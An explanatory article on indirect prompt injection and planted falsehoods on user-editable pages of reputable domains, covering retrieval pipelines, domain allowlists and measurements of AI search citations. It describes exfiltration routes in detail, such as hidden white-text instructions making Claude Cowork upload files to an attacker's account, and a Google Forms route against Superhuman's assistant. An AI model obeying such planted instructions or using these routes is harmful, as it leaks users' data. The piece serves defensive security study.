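# Injection through user-editable pages on reputable domains

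## How AI systems come to read pages that strangers can edit

Injection through user-editable pages influences an AI system by putting text on a website that the system already treats as trustworthy. Someone can do this without access to the AI system or the website's servers. They write a forum comment, change a wiki article, post a product review or upload a document, as any member of the public may, and wait for an AI system to collect the page. Such text is called user-generated content because people outside the site's staff can post or edit it. Publisher content is text that the organisation running the site writes or commissions. Many well-known domains carry both, sometimes on the same page, as when a newspaper runs readers' comments below an article.

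The AI systems discussed here run on large language models, which produce text by repeatedly predicting a likely next fragment. A model learns from text collected up to a certain date. For anything newer or more obscure, it needs outside text, which developers can supply in several ways.

### Systems that fetch text

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program called a retriever searches a store of documents for passages that resemble the user's question and gives the model the best matches along with the question. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, describe the usual design, in which the retriever turns the question and documents into lists of numbers that roughly capture meaning and returns the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. In many deployments the store is a fixed collection that few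 people can change, such as a company's manuals.

AI search replaces that store with the web. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) uses "generative search engine" for any AI-powered system that retrieves sources in response to a query and summarizes them. Anthropic's *Web search tool*, a manual for developers who build on its Claude models, describes the steps. The model decides from the prompt whether to search, Anthropic's servers run the search and return the results, the cycle repeats if necessary, and the final response includes citations.

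A deep-research agent does the same on a larger scale and delivers a report. The survey *Deep Research* (2025) divides the work into planning, question developing, web exploration and report generation. The agent may write dozens of search queries to answer one user question. Three open-source agents that Zhang and colleagues examined, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, also keep a local store of sources and interim findings, which shapes the report. Text that enters this store early can therefore influence what the agent writes much later.

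Browsing agents operate a web browser much as a person would. *Deep Research Agents* (2025) contrasts agents that only send queries to a search service with browsing agents, which open tabs, click on results, scroll, fill in forms and download files. Browsing agents can therefore change things on a website as well as read them.

### One comment, from forum to answer

Suppose someone comments on an old forum thread about leaving a broadband contract and recommends a cancellation service that does not exist. The comment changes the thread's text but not its address, its age or the existing links to it from other sites.

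A search engine can return the comment only after its crawler, a program that follows links from page to page, revisits the thread and the engine adds the new text to its index. OpenAI runs one crawler for ChatGPT's search features and a separate agent that may visit a page when a user asks a question. Site owners can keep the crawler away through robots.txt, a file of rules for visiting programs, but OpenAI warns that those rules may not apply to visits that a user triggers. Such a visit can also pick up a comment that no crawler has collected yet.

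When a user asks how to get out of a broadband contract, the system rarely searches for that exact sentence. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) reports that ChatGPT splits a question into several keyword-style queries. The commenter can't know these queries in advance, which is one reason to post on an established thread that already appears in searches for the topic rather than start a new page and hope it ranks.

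If the thread is among the results, the system may receive the whole page or only a snippet, the couple of dozen words that a search engine shows under a link. OpenAI's tool for developers treats searching, opening a page and finding text within a page as separate actions. The difference matters to the attacker because one planted sentence can make up a large part of a snippet, whereas on the full page it appears among all the other comments. The three open-source agents normally receive only snippets of Reddit threads, because Reddit blocks the simple requests they use to try to fetch pages.

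Retrieval usually brings back more text than the system will use, so the next stage is selection. The pipeline in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) ranks the candidates again, removes duplicates and prefers recent or relevant sources. Individual systems cut in their own ways:

- Co-STORM joins the retrieved texts and truncates them to 1,000 words for each turn of a dialogue between its agents, though it may bring leftover passages back in a later turn.
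- STORM truncates to 4,000 words.
- OmniThink chops pages into pieces of about 1,000 characters and, for each section of its report, picks the three pieces closest in meaning.

A word limit is more likely to cut a comment at the bottom of a thread than one near the top. Anthropic's basic search tool loads every search result into the context window, which is all the text available to the model when it produces a response. In newer versions, the model can first write and run code to filter the results.

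The text that survives can then shape the answer, which may cite the thread and recommend the invented service, or cite the thread without naming the service. Zhang and colleagues therefore distinguish between exposure, citation and mention. Exposure means that the search returns the altered text to the system during a run. The citation rate is the share of answers that cite the planted page, and the mention rate is the share that repeat the planted name or claim. It is ordinary for a system to cite a page that strangers can edit. In the sample response in Anthropic's manual, the model searches for the birth date of the mathematician Claude Shannon, receives his Wikipedia article and cites it. A browsing agent could also visit the website of the false cancellation service and enter the user's account details.

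### Planted instructions and planted falsehoods

The broadband comment is a planted falsehood, which is false or promotional text that contains no command and works because the system repeats it and somebody believes it. A planted instruction is text meant to make an AI system do something its user did not ask for. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection because the attacker reaches the system only through material it collects.

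OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) says that early attacks could be as simple as editing a Wikipedia article to include direct instructions to visiting AI agents. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) gives the example of an assistant that encounters harmful instructions in a review or a comment on a listing while researching a holiday. Researchers had already demonstrated a real Reddit comment hijacking a browser assistant. Attackers can also use hidden text, which people don't see when the page is displayed normally but software reading the page receives. *Indirect Prompt Injection remains a fundamental security challenge for AI*, from the browser company Brave, describes white text on a white background and zero-width characters.

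A planted instruction has to pass through the retrieval stages, and then the model has to follow it. Gupta and Tembey (2026) stress in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* that the presence of an injection in the input does not mean that the model recognises it, still less that it complies. Serious harm usually also requires what OpenAI, borrowing from software security, calls a "sink", a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending information to a third party or following a link. The "source" is the attacker's way of influencing the system. An attacker who wants to steal data can do little with a system that can only summarise public pages. Several product controls restrict sinks. For instance, ChatGPT's agent pauses for confirmation before it completes a purchase, and users can have it work without being logged in to their accounts.

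A planted falsehood only has to reach the model, fit the question well enough for the model to use it, and sound plausible enough for the reader to accept the answer. It doesn't need a sink or a model that follows injected instructions. If the reader then pays a fraudulent service, a control that watches for risky actions by the agent won't prevent the harm, because the reader made the payment.

In practice, the boundary is less clear than these definitions suggest. OpenAI reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people through pretexts and false authority, and that filtering them out is much the same problem as detecting a lie. One of its examples is an apartment listing with text that instructs the assistant to choose that apartment whatever the user's criteria, so the instruction works as an advertisement.

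### One stream of words

Planted instructions can work because the software joins the developer's instructions, the user's request and the retrieved pages into a single sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), even though their sources may deserve very different degrees of trust. Gupta and Tembey explain that the same layers of the model process the whole sequence, and that no hard barrier in the architecture separates instructions from data.

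In SQL injection, an older kind of attack, an attacker types database commands into a field on a web page, and a badly built site executes them. Programmers can reliably prevent this with parameterised queries, which pass the contents of the field to the database in a form it can never interpret as a command. David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre, that language models offer no equivalent. Inside the model, he writes, "there is only ever 'next token'". If a recruiter's system prompts a model to score a CV that contains a hidden instruction to approve the candidate, the model receives the request and the hidden instruction as the same kind of input.

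Developers try to separate instructions from data by putting markers around retrieved text, labeling it as data, or training models to give priority to instructions from the developer and the user. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes delimiters, labels and warnings as useful engineering practice, but not a hard security boundary. David C also accepts that such techniques lower the risk, but doubts that any of them will remove it. OpenAI is somewhat more hopeful. It says that models have become less vulnerable to crude commands, and it expects that a maximally intelligent model would resist social engineering better than a human agent, although it adds that relying on this is not always feasible or cost-effective. A better boundary between instructions and data would do little against planted falsehoods, because the model is supposed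 to take facts from the pages it retrieves.

### Kinds of platform, and who checks the posts

How easily a stranger can plant either kind of text depends on the platform. The publication barrier is how hard it is for a newcomer to get text onto a site and keep it there. It depends largely on whether anyone checks a post before the public can see it.

On an open-edit platform, such as a wiki, users can change existing text. Most edits to Wikipedia appear immediately. Volunteers and automated programs check recent changes and undo bad ones, and administrators can restrict editing on articles that attract disruptive edits. The software stores each version of a page as a revision, with its author and time, so reversing an edit takes a few clicks once somebody notices the problem.

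On append-only platforms, such as forums and comment sections, users can add text but cannot change what others have written. Reddit leaves most of the checking to volunteer moderators in each community (a "subreddit"), who set their own rules. They usually remove posts after publication, but may use automatic filters to hold some back. Standards therefore differ between communities on the same domain and change over time. Zhang and colleagues report that a subreddit on medical supplements changed its moderation practices after recognising that it was a target of manipulation. In a typical public project on a code-hosting site, a maintainer must approve a stranger's change to the code, but anyone with an account can open an issue (a public report of a fault or a request), which appears immediately.

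Open-account publishing covers blogging services, newsletter hosts and video sites, where anyone who registers gets their own pages. Usually no editor reads a piece before it is published. The company relies on automated detection and complaints, and looks for spam and illegal material more than factual errors. The same is broadly true of document hosting, where users upload files or share them by link. Preprint servers, which host research papers before peer review, are stricter. Many screen submissions, though not to the standard of a journal.

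Shops and travel sites often check reviews automatically before publishing them, and some accept reviews only from customers with a recorded purchase. The purchase requirement makes a false review more expensive to post, but a cheap purchase may be enough to meet it. Reviews also appear on the same page as the seller's product description, so a program that extracts the page's text may collect both together.

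### Allowlists and reputation scores

A developer who cannot inspect every page can still choose among sites. The bluntest tool is an allowlist, which limits a system to retrieving from listed domains, while a blocklist excludes only the domains on it. Each request to Anthropic's search tool can use one or the other, but not both. According to Anthropic's *Server tools*, an entry for example.com also covers subdomains such as docs.example.com, and for searches a developer can narrow an entry to one part of a site, such as example.com/blog. The tool that fetches whole pages matches on the domain alone.

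A reputation score grades sites instead of simply allowing or blocking them. A system can use the score to rank its results or to drop any that fall below a threshold. Some scores are based partly on links. *CAAFC* (2026), which explains how Google ranks results, describes links from other websites as "votes of confidence" in a page, with links from established sites adding most to its authority. Other scores come from people who assess websites by hand.

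Allowlists and site-wide scores both rely on domain-level trust, which means applying one judgement of trustworthiness to every page under a domain name. This is a reasonable shortcut when an organisation's own staff write everything on its site. If the site also takes posts from the public, the filter treats a stranger's new comment the same way as the pages the staff wrote, because it checks the domain and not who wrote the text.

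## What a domain name tells a retrieval system, and what it leaves out

A program that opens a page at reddit.com can be confident that the page comes from a server Reddit controls. The server presents a certificate, a file signed by an outside organisation to confirm that whoever runs the server also controls the domain name. The certificate also lets the two computers encrypt their traffic, so nobody in between can alter the page undetected.

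A certificate establishes little more than that the applicant controls the domain name. Most issuers check this automatically and don't look at what the site publishes. Control can also pass to someone else while the name stays on a list of trusted sites. Simon Willison, a software developer who keeps a public log of attacks on AI products, described such a case in September 2025. Salesforce's AgentForce could load images only from approved domains, but one of them had expired. Security researchers registered it and showed that a planted instruction could send data about sales leads to their own server.

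A certificate also doesn't identify who wrote a page. Reddit runs the server, but its users write the threads, and the same certificate covers a moderator's notice and a comment from an account opened that morning. A single score for the domain therefore has to summarise the work of a very large number of authors.

### An average over authors, and an attacker who picks the page

Suppose a forum has 10 million pages and attackers have poisoned 1,000 of them. Someone who opened a page at random would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of landing on a poisoned one, so a rating service could fairly give the forum a high score.

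Search engines don't pick pages at random. Suppose 10,000 people ask an AI system how to leave a broadband contract, each in their own words, and the search returns the same old thread for 8,000 of them. If that thread is one of the 1,000 with planted text, the system receives that text in all 8,000 cases. If each search had drawn five random pages from the forum, the system would have received planted text in about five cases.

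If *b* of a domain's *N* pages are poisoned, the score depends on *b/N*, while exposure for a given question depends on the share of people whose phrasing brings up a poisoned page, not on *N*. If the attackers had poisoned only the broadband thread, the forum's share of bad pages would have been a thousand times smaller, leaving it 99.99999% clean, but the system would still have received the planted text in 8,000 cases.

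These figures are invented, and the result depends heavily on the 8,000. If every phrasing returned different threads, an attacker would need to poison many pages to reach the same number of people, and the domain's average would be a better guide to the risk. How often a page recurs across related searches should be measured, as Zhang and colleagues did for research agents.

A domain score can even help the attacker. If a search system ranks every page on a reputable domain a little higher, it also ranks the planted comment higher. This gives the attacker a reason to post there instead of on an obscure site.

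### What moderation does to the average

One could object that the average across a reputable forum's pages does carry information about any single page. The forum has a clean record because its moderators removed the bad posts, and they will probably remove the next one too.

When errors occur at random, a domain's average reliability is a good guide to each of its pages. If careless users misquote prices all over a forum and moderators catch 95% of the mistakes wherever they occur, the surviving mistakes are about equally rare on every page.

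Attackers can choose an old thread that search engines return often but moderators seldom revisit, and a claim that a volunteer can't check quickly, such as the name of a plausible cancellation service. Such posts make up so little of what moderators handle that their removal rate could be far below 95% without visibly changing the rate for the whole site.

Attackers can also try again. If moderators remove each attempt with a probability of 95%, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts survives is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. This overestimates the chance for an attacker who keeps posting the same name, since moderators may ban the account or start watching for the name, making later attempts less likely to survive than the first.

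Moderation may also be strongest on the pages where an attack would do the most damage. Wikipedia's editors can follow particular articles and see each change, and popular articles tend to have more followers. Forums are less likely to fit this pattern, because moderators mostly look at new threads while search engines may keep sending readers to old ones.

A developer has good reason to prefer a well-moderated forum to a neglected one. But the domain's overall record doesn't show how often moderators remove carefully written false posts from the particular pages the system retrieves, and the developer would need to know that to estimate the risk from a deliberate attack.

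### Domain filters in AI search tools

AI developers mainly let users control which web sources a system searches by domain. OpenAI's developer guide *Web search* describes a filter that accepts up to 100 allowed or 100 blocked domains and includes their subdomains. The guide's sample request, about a diabetes drug, allows five medical sites: PubMed, ClinicalTrials.gov, the World Health Organization and two United States health agencies. It blocks Reddit, Quora and Wikipedia entirely.

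That allowlist is a reasonable answer to the averaging problem, because a stranger can't add a comment to a health agency's guidance. But the organisation that runs one of these sites doesn't always write its content. The US National Library of Medicine runs ClinicalTrials.gov, but the organisations and researchers behind each trial write its entry. The real reason to trust the site more than a forum is that publishing there is much harder. The blocklist has an obvious drawback, which is that it removes Wikipedia's good articles along with any bad ones.

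Programmers have a harder choice, because much of the help they need is on sites where strangers post. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Web Search Configuration*, a blog guide to OpenAI's coding agent Codex, calls the allowlist "the single most effective defence against prompt injection through web search". His sample list of five domains includes github.com and stackoverflow.com. The list usefully blocks a website that an attacker set up yesterday, but it still lets through an answer that the same attacker posted on Stack Overflow.

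Some filters, such as the one in Anthropic's search tool, can match paths as well as domains, but path rules help only if a site keeps its users' text under separate paths. Google's search tool accepts a list of blocked domains but not a list of allowed ones, according to Posit's documentation for chatlas, a library that works with several companies' models.

Ratings of news sites have the same limitation. NewsGuard, a company whose journalists assess news sites, scores sites out of 100 on criteria that concern the publisher, such as whether it corrects errors and discloses its owners. A system that applies the score to a whole page also applies it to readers' comments, whose writers have no such obligations. NewsGuard gives sites that mainly host users' unvetted posts a separate label instead of a score. This avoids a misleading average, but it leaves a retrieval system with no rating for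 some of the sites it retrieves most.

### Network allowlists for agents

Agents that run code usually have a second list, which determines the servers their programs may contact. It is mainly meant to stop stolen data from leaving, but it also limits what the programs can download.

Codex has no internet access by default while it works on a task in OpenAI's cloud. Developers who turn access on can choose a preset list of 71 domains, including github.com, gitlab.com and google.com, which OpenAI's *Agent internet access* prints in full. The same document illustrates prompt injection with a GitHub issue that tells the agent to run a script, which then sends details of the latest code change to an outside server. The preset would let the agent read the issue, because github.com is on the list, but would block the outside server, which isn't.

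PromptArmor, a company that sells protection against such attacks, rates the preset as high risk and a list that the developer chooses as medium risk. It gives its reasons in *What domains should I add to my allowlist?* (2026), which goes through the domains that people commonly approve:

- Anyone with a free account can publish a package on npm, the main library of JavaScript code, so an attacker can have an agent publish stolen data there.
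- Anyone can publish on GitHub, so an agent that has already followed one planted instruction can collect more from an approved domain.
- docs.google.com also hosts Google Forms, which can accept answers through a web address. An agent can hand over data just by requesting a page.
- An entry such as *.amazonaws.com covers storage that any Amazon cloud customer can rent, including the attacker.

The Google Forms problem also weakens another of OpenAI's controls, which restricts an agent to the types of web request normally used for reading. In January 2026, Willison described an attack on Superhuman's AI email assistant that used such a form. An instruction planted in one email caused the assistant to send the contents of dozens of others to the attacker's form. The product allowed images from docs.google.com, and an image request was enough to submit the form. Superhuman has since fixed the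 fault. In November 2025, Willison had noted that the default list for the browser in Google's Antigravity programming tool included webhook.site, where anyone can create an address and watch the requests that arrive.

Encryption is part of the reason these lists include only domains. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* explains that its coding agent, Claude Code, sends network traffic through a proxy, a program that forwards or refuses requests. The proxy starts with no approved domains and prompts the user about each new one. It decides by host name alone and does not decrypt the traffic. Because the rest of the web address is encrypted, the proxy can detect that a program is contacting github.com but not which project or issue it is requesting. An older version of Anthropic's documentation warned that approving a domain as broad as github.com might let data out.

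GitHub's firewall for its Copilot coding agent offers finer control, letting an administrator approve a single path on a host. But it covers only programs that the agent starts through its command line, not the separate connectors that supply the agent with outside tools and data. GitHub also warns that sophisticated attacks may get around the firewall.

### How browsers dealt with the same problem

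Browser designers had to deal with the difference between operator and author long before AI search. A web page can contain scripts, which are small programs that the browser runs. Without restrictions, a script from a hostile site could read the user's email in another tab. The same-origin rule prevents this: a script from one origin normally can't read data from another. A page's origin is the combination of its protocol (such as https), host name and port number.

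This rule also treats everything on a host alike. If a stranger gets a script onto a bank's host, the script runs with the same access as the bank's own code. Companies that accept files from users therefore moved the files to other domains. GitHub moved its users' websites from github.com to github.io in 2013. It serves users' raw files from githubusercontent.com, and Google uses googleusercontent.com similarly. A hostile script in one of these files runs in an origin without access to the visitor's main account.

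The move did not protect GitHub's users from each other. A page on a subdomain can normally set cookies, the small records that keep people logged in, for the parent domain and so interfere with neighbouring subdomains. Browsers prevent this with the Public Suffix List, which volunteers maintain with support from Mozilla. It lists domains under which unrelated people can hold their own names, such as co.uk and github.io. Browsers refuse to set a cookie for an entire public suffix, so alice.github.io and bob.github.io are as separate as two companies' sites under co.uk.

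A retrieval system could use the list in the same way and judge Alice's site separately from Bob's. OpenAI's and Anthropic's search filters don't do this by default, because an entry for a domain includes its subdomains. A developer who approved github.io would approve every user's website on it.

The list can't separate authors who share a host name, as they usually do on Reddit, Wikipedia and GitHub's issue pages. Browser engineers had little reason to separate them, because a forum removes or disables any script in a comment before displaying it, and the remaining text can't do anything to a browser. The text can mislead a human reader, but the same-origin rule was never meant to prevent that.

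An attack on a language model can consist entirely of text. A planted instruction or falsehood is ordinary prose, so the forum's script removal leaves it unchanged. The model then receives it in one sequence with text from every other host, whereas a browser would have kept the origins separate. Allowlists can also undo the separation that site owners created. GitHub keeps some files off its main domain because strangers wrote them, but Codex's preset allowlist contains githubusercontent.com as well as github.com, so those files get the same permission as the main domain.

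### When the approved domain also serves the attacker

Because a domain name doesn't identify who is using the domain, approving it can also let data out, as happened with Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work. Cowork runs programs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside the user's own, and these programs can contact only approved domains. The approved domains include api.anthropic.com because Cowork needs Anthropic's service to function, but every other customer of that service uses the same domain.

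PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* appeared in January 2026, two days after Anthropic released Cowork as a research preview. In the demonstration, a user gives Cowork access to a folder of confidential property documents and uploads a file found online that supposedly teaches Claude how to analyse them. When the user asks for an analysis, Claude follows instructions hidden in the file in tiny white type and uploads the largest document to Anthropic's file storage, using the attacker's API key, a code that identifies a customer's account. The network filter allows the upload because the domain is approved. The document arrives in the attacker's account, and the user never has to approve anything.

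PromptArmor ran this demonstration on Claude Haiku, a smaller model. PromptArmor describes Claude Opus 4.5 as more resistant to injection, but also got it to leak customer records by the same route after it read a malicious integration guide.

Anthropic already knew about the route. Security researcher Johann Rehberger's *Claude Pirate*, published on Embrace The Red, had demonstrated it in October 2025 against the feature that lets Claude run code in its ordinary chat product. In his demonstration, a malicious document caused Claude to upload the user's most recent conversation. Anthropic closed his report within an hour as out of scope, then said five days later that this had been a mistake. Rehberger suggested letting the virtual environment communicate only with the logged-in user's account.

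Anthropic eventually did much the same. *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, says the company's engineers had thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations but now think it is better understood as a "capability grant". By approving api.anthropic.com, they had also approved uploads to any Anthropic account. They added a proxy inside the virtual machine that forwards a request to the service only if it carries the token issued for that session, which blocks requests made with an attacker's key. The proxy has to be there because Anthropic's servers can't tell Cowork's requests from any other customer's.

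The fix does not restrict what Cowork reads. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, points out that web search and page fetching in Cowork bypass the network controls, so a company that shortens its list of approved domains may wrongly believe it has also limited the pages the agent can see. Anthropic acknowledges a related problem with connectors. A GitHub connector can pass every malware check and still load a project description that contains planted instructions. The proxy can check a token that identifies the account when files are sent out, but forum comments normally reach the model without comparable proof of who wrote them.

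## Measurements of who can write on the sites that AI search cites

Posting on a reputable site helps an attacker only if AI systems read that site. Several research groups have measured how often AI search cites sites that accept outsiders' text. They put a fixed set of questions to AI search systems, collect the cited URLs and sort the sites by how easily a newcomer could publish there. The researchers don't plant any text, so the results describe the opportunity for an attack, not how often attacks succeed.

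### Grading publishers by publication barrier

In *Exposing Citation Vulnerabilities in Generative Engines*, Mochizuki, Komatsu and colleagues (2025) graded sites by how hard it is to publish on them, which they call the "content-injection barrier". Their questions were about political parties, so they first compared each citation's domain with a list of the party's official domains and counted a match as a primary source.

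For every other citation, they gave two AI models with web search the page's address and its WHOIS record, which is the public registration data for a domain. Each model then named the kind of publisher. Where the two models disagreed, the authors decided by hand. The kind of publisher determined the barrier:

- **Low:** platforms where users can post or edit freely, and sites whose owners publish whatever they like, such as personal blogs.
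- **Medium:** news media, and other companies and organisations with some editorial process.
- **High:** universities and governments, whose authors are supposed to stay neutral.

Websites of rival parties form a separate class, "opponent sources".

Grading the publisher makes sense because an attacker controls the text of a planted page and can write it to pass almost any quality test. But the low-barrier class combines attackers' own websites, which an allowlist would block, with posts on forums that the allowlist may include. Like other site-wide scores, the method also fails to separate a reader's comment on a newspaper's website from the article above it, and counts both as medium-barrier.

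The paper's introduction gives Reddit as an example of a low-barrier source, but the instructions to the two models list it with newspapers and television under mass media, a medium-barrier category. If the models followed those instructions, the published low-barrier shares leave out Reddit and are too small.

### Political questions in the United States and Japan

In September 2025, Mochizuki and colleagues put 20 questions about each of nine Japanese and five American parties to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, with web search on. Most questions offered a choice, such as whether the party prioritizes limiting government debt over investing for growth. They asked each question five times because the answers and citations vary between attempts, and collected 4,200 answers.

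For the Japanese parties, all three systems took 61% to 63% of their citations from the parties' own websites. For the American parties, the share was 44% for GPT-5, 28% for Claude and 27% for Gemini. Gemini used low-barrier sources most, at 31% of its citations for the American parties and 20% for the Japanese ones. GPT-5's low-barrier share was 7% for the Japanese parties and at most 8% for the American ones, for which primary, medium-barrier and high-barrier sources made up 92%. The paper's summary gives a low-barrier share of approximately 30%, which is close to Gemini's American figure but well above GPT-5's.

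The systems differed most on small parties. For the Libertarian and Constitution parties, more than 90% of GPT-5's citations came from the parties themselves, while around 40% of the other two systems' citations came from low-barrier sources.

In a second study, *Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes* (August 2026), Mochizuki, Noguchi and Komatsu asked three AI search systems 33 questions about each of 13 political parties. The questions covered topics from the Manifesto Project, which political scientists use to classify party programmes. The researchers repeated the questions for three types of user, whom they described to the systems as politically ignorant, a well-informed conservative or a well-informed progressive. This produced 3,861 answers in May 2026.

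This time GPT-5 took 67% of its American and 83% of its Japanese citations from the parties' own sites, and at most 0.1% from low-barrier sources in either country. Gemini, now in version 2.5 Flash, took 13% of its American and 17% of its Japanese citations from low-barrier sources. Claude relied most on medium-barrier sources, which supplied 59% of its American citations. The description of the user made almost no difference to the share of citations from each barrier level.

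Gemini's low-barrier share for American parties was less than half its level eight months earlier, and GPT-5's share in Japan had fallen almost to zero. The questions, the list of Japanese parties and the version of Gemini had also changed, so these figures can't show that AI search became safer, but they suggest that a developer shouldn't rely on a single measurement for long. Both studies used the same version of Claude, from May 2025.

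Mochizuki, Noguchi and Komatsu work at QueryLift, a Tokyo company. According to Compalyze, a Japanese site that collects company data, QueryLift monitors the answers ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini give about its clients and places content online to correct them. A company in that business benefits if customers believe that AI search is easy to poison. The authors have made their questions and answers available, so others can check the counts.

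### Ruling and opposition parties

The second study concludes that ruling parties have a "broader attack surface" than opposition parties. In the American figures behind this conclusion, the Republicans were the ruling party, and the Democratic, Green, Libertarian and Constitution parties were the opposition.

| System | Republican Party: primary sources | Republican Party: medium-barrier sources | Opposition parties: primary sources |
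|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 10.3% | 21.8% | 86.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.9% | 58.5% | 19.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.9% | 78.9% | 21.3% |

The table shows that the systems seldom cited the Republican Party's own websites, but not that they cited pages where strangers can write. Claude mostly cited news media and other organisations with editors, where an attacker would find it hard to publish. GPT-5 took about two thirds of its Republican citations from sources that were neither primary nor medium-barrier. Since it cited almost no low-barrier sources, these must have been mainly government, university or rival-party sites. The conclusion holds only if citing any site other than a party's own counts as added risk.

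Holding power may not be the cause either. The American comparison sets one large party against a group that includes three small ones, and the earlier study found few primary sources for both Republicans and Democrats. Mochizuki and colleagues suggest that other people write more on the web about major parties, so those parties' own pages make up a smaller share of the text about them. As a counterexample, they report that the Green Party had far more Google hits than either major party, yet the systems often cited its own site. The difference between ruling and opposition parties, measured by effect size, was less than half as large in Japan as in the United States.

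### What a citation leaves out

A citation doesn't show how much of the page reached the answer. In the 2025 study, Mochizuki and colleagues used a language model to compare every sentence of an answer with every sentence of each cited page. The model scored how close each pair was in meaning, up to a maximum of 1, and they kept the highest score for each page. They treated scores below 0.8 as weak links and scores of at least 0.9 as strong ones. Low-barrier pages were more common among the weak links, and the parties' own pages were more common among the strong ones.

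The 2026 study also measured how much of an answer's text each source supported. In Japan, low-barrier sources made up 17% of Gemini's citations but only about 10% by this measure. This is only slightly reassuring, because a planted falsehood may be a single company name in an otherwise accurate sentence, which neither measure would detect.

Systems also read pages that they never cite, and an instruction planted on such a page can still affect the model, so citation counts understate exposure. The 2025 study could compare visited and cited pages only for GPT-5, because OpenAI's interface listed both. The pages GPT-5 cited tended to contain more links and more bulleted lists than the pages it visited. Zhang and colleagues recorded the addresses that three deep-research agents retrieved and found that 17% to 23% were on platforms for user-generated content, with Reddit making up the largest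 share.

For the second study, Mochizuki and colleagues tried to determine whether the search or the model's choice among the results decides which publishers are cited. The companies don't disclose which search engines they use, so the researchers substituted the top ten results from Brave's search service. When Claude answered questions about the Republican Party, primary sources made up about the same small share of its citations as of Brave's results, with an average difference of 0.3 percentage points. The researchers infer that the search step largely determines which sources a system cites, perhaps because the models write queries that don't return the party's site.

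This explanation fits GPT-5 poorly. For the American opposition parties, the share of primary sources in its citations differed from the share in Brave's results by an average of 39 percentage points. Either OpenAI's search returns very different pages from Brave's, or GPT-5 selects strongly among the pages it receives. Which of these is true matters for defence, because training a model to choose better sources helps only if the search returns some.

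### Questions without an official answer

Questions about a party's policies are a favourable case, since the party itself publishes the answer. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) covered a much wider range of topics. One of its questions was which of two brands of leggings will last longer, to which no organisation publishes an official answer. The 120 questions were split equally between product recommendations, technical documentation, news, and experience or opinion, with roughly half in Chinese and half in English.

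In March 2026 they asked ten consumer services each question once: ChatGPT, Google AI, Grok, Perplexity, DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi, Qwen, Wenxin and Yuanbao. The answers contained 17,211 citations to 6,356 domains. Grok averaged 52 citations per question and produced more than a third of the total, while Qwen averaged fewer than seven, so the figures for individual services are more informative than the totals.

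Some services concentrated their citations on a few sites. Wenxin, which belongs to the Chinese search company Baidu, took 70.8% of its citations from 20 domains. DeepSeek's citations were the least concentrated, at 20.5%. Wenxin's most cited source was Baidu's publishing platform, Baijiahao, which supplied a fifth of its citations. Doubao and Yuanbao also cited their parent companies' sites far more often than the other services did. The most cited domain was Wikipedia on ChatGPT, with only 3.2% of citations, Reddit on Google AI and Grok, and YouTube on Perplexity.

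The most-cited domains differ between services. Liu and colleagues measured the overlap between two services' lists by dividing the number of shared domains by the number of distinct domains across both lists. Google AI and Grok shared eight of their top ten, which gives 8/12, or 0.67. Across all pairs of services, the average for the top 20 was 0.2, or six or seven shared domains. An attacker who wants to reach users of several services may therefore have to post on several sites.

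Liu and colleagues then checked which of the most-cited domains let ordinary users publish. Between six and ten of each service's top ten did, with an average of 8.2. The average for the top 20 was 12.7, which implies that about 4.5 of the domains ranked 11th to 20th did. The ten most-cited domains were therefore more likely to allow user posts than the next ten.

The authors note that they checked domains, not individual pages, so their result does not mean that strangers wrote 82% of the cited pages. YouTube accepts videos from anyone, but a cited video may come from a manufacturer or a broadcaster. The ten leading domains may also supply only a small part of a service's citations. ChatGPT's top domain provided 3.2%, so its top ten together can't have provided more than 32%.

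Other studies classify sources in ways that make Wikipedia and the large Chinese portals hard to place. *Answer Bubbles* (2026) found that OpenAI's Search GPT cited Wikipedia for 49% of queries, and Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, cited it for 28%. AI Overviews also cited Facebook for 10% of queries, Quora for 8% and Reddit for 7%. All four sites appeared more often in Google's ordinary results, where Reddit appeared for 42% of queries. Although Wikipedia, the site Search GPT cites most, is an open-edit platform, the paper describes Search GPT as favouring authoritative, editorially curated content.

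*What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (2026) attributes 16.4% of about 159,000 citations to social media and independent creators, and counts news media and industry portals separately. The share of citations that go to sites where outsiders can publish may be higher, because the well-known news portals Sohu and NetEase also publish articles from people who register an account. Liu and colleagues confirmed this by trying it.

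### Opening accounts on 22 platforms

A site that accepts user posts may still block new users. In April 2026, Liu and colleagues tried to register three accounts on each of 22 platforms that AI search cites often or widely. From each account that worked, they published up to 20 harmless test posts, stopping if the platform imposed a limit. They also noted how long any review took and how likely the platform was to delete a post, based on its documentation and their own experience.

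Fifteen of the 22 had low or medium barriers both to opening an account and to posting. Counting accounts alone, 19 did. On 18 platforms, posts appeared within minutes or without any visible delay. The details varied a good deal:

| Platform | Needed to register | Limit on a new account | Risk of deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | Email | None found in 20 posts | Low |
| Medium | Email | 2 posts a day | Low |
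| YouTube | Google account | None found for videos | Low |
| Baijiahao | Phone number | 15 posts a day | Low |
| Sohu | Real-name identification | 5 posts a day | Low |
| NetEase | Real-name identification, with a week's delay | 6 posts a day | High |
| Toutiao | Phone number | Certification needed before posting | Not tested |
| Reddit | Email | Minimum karma | High |

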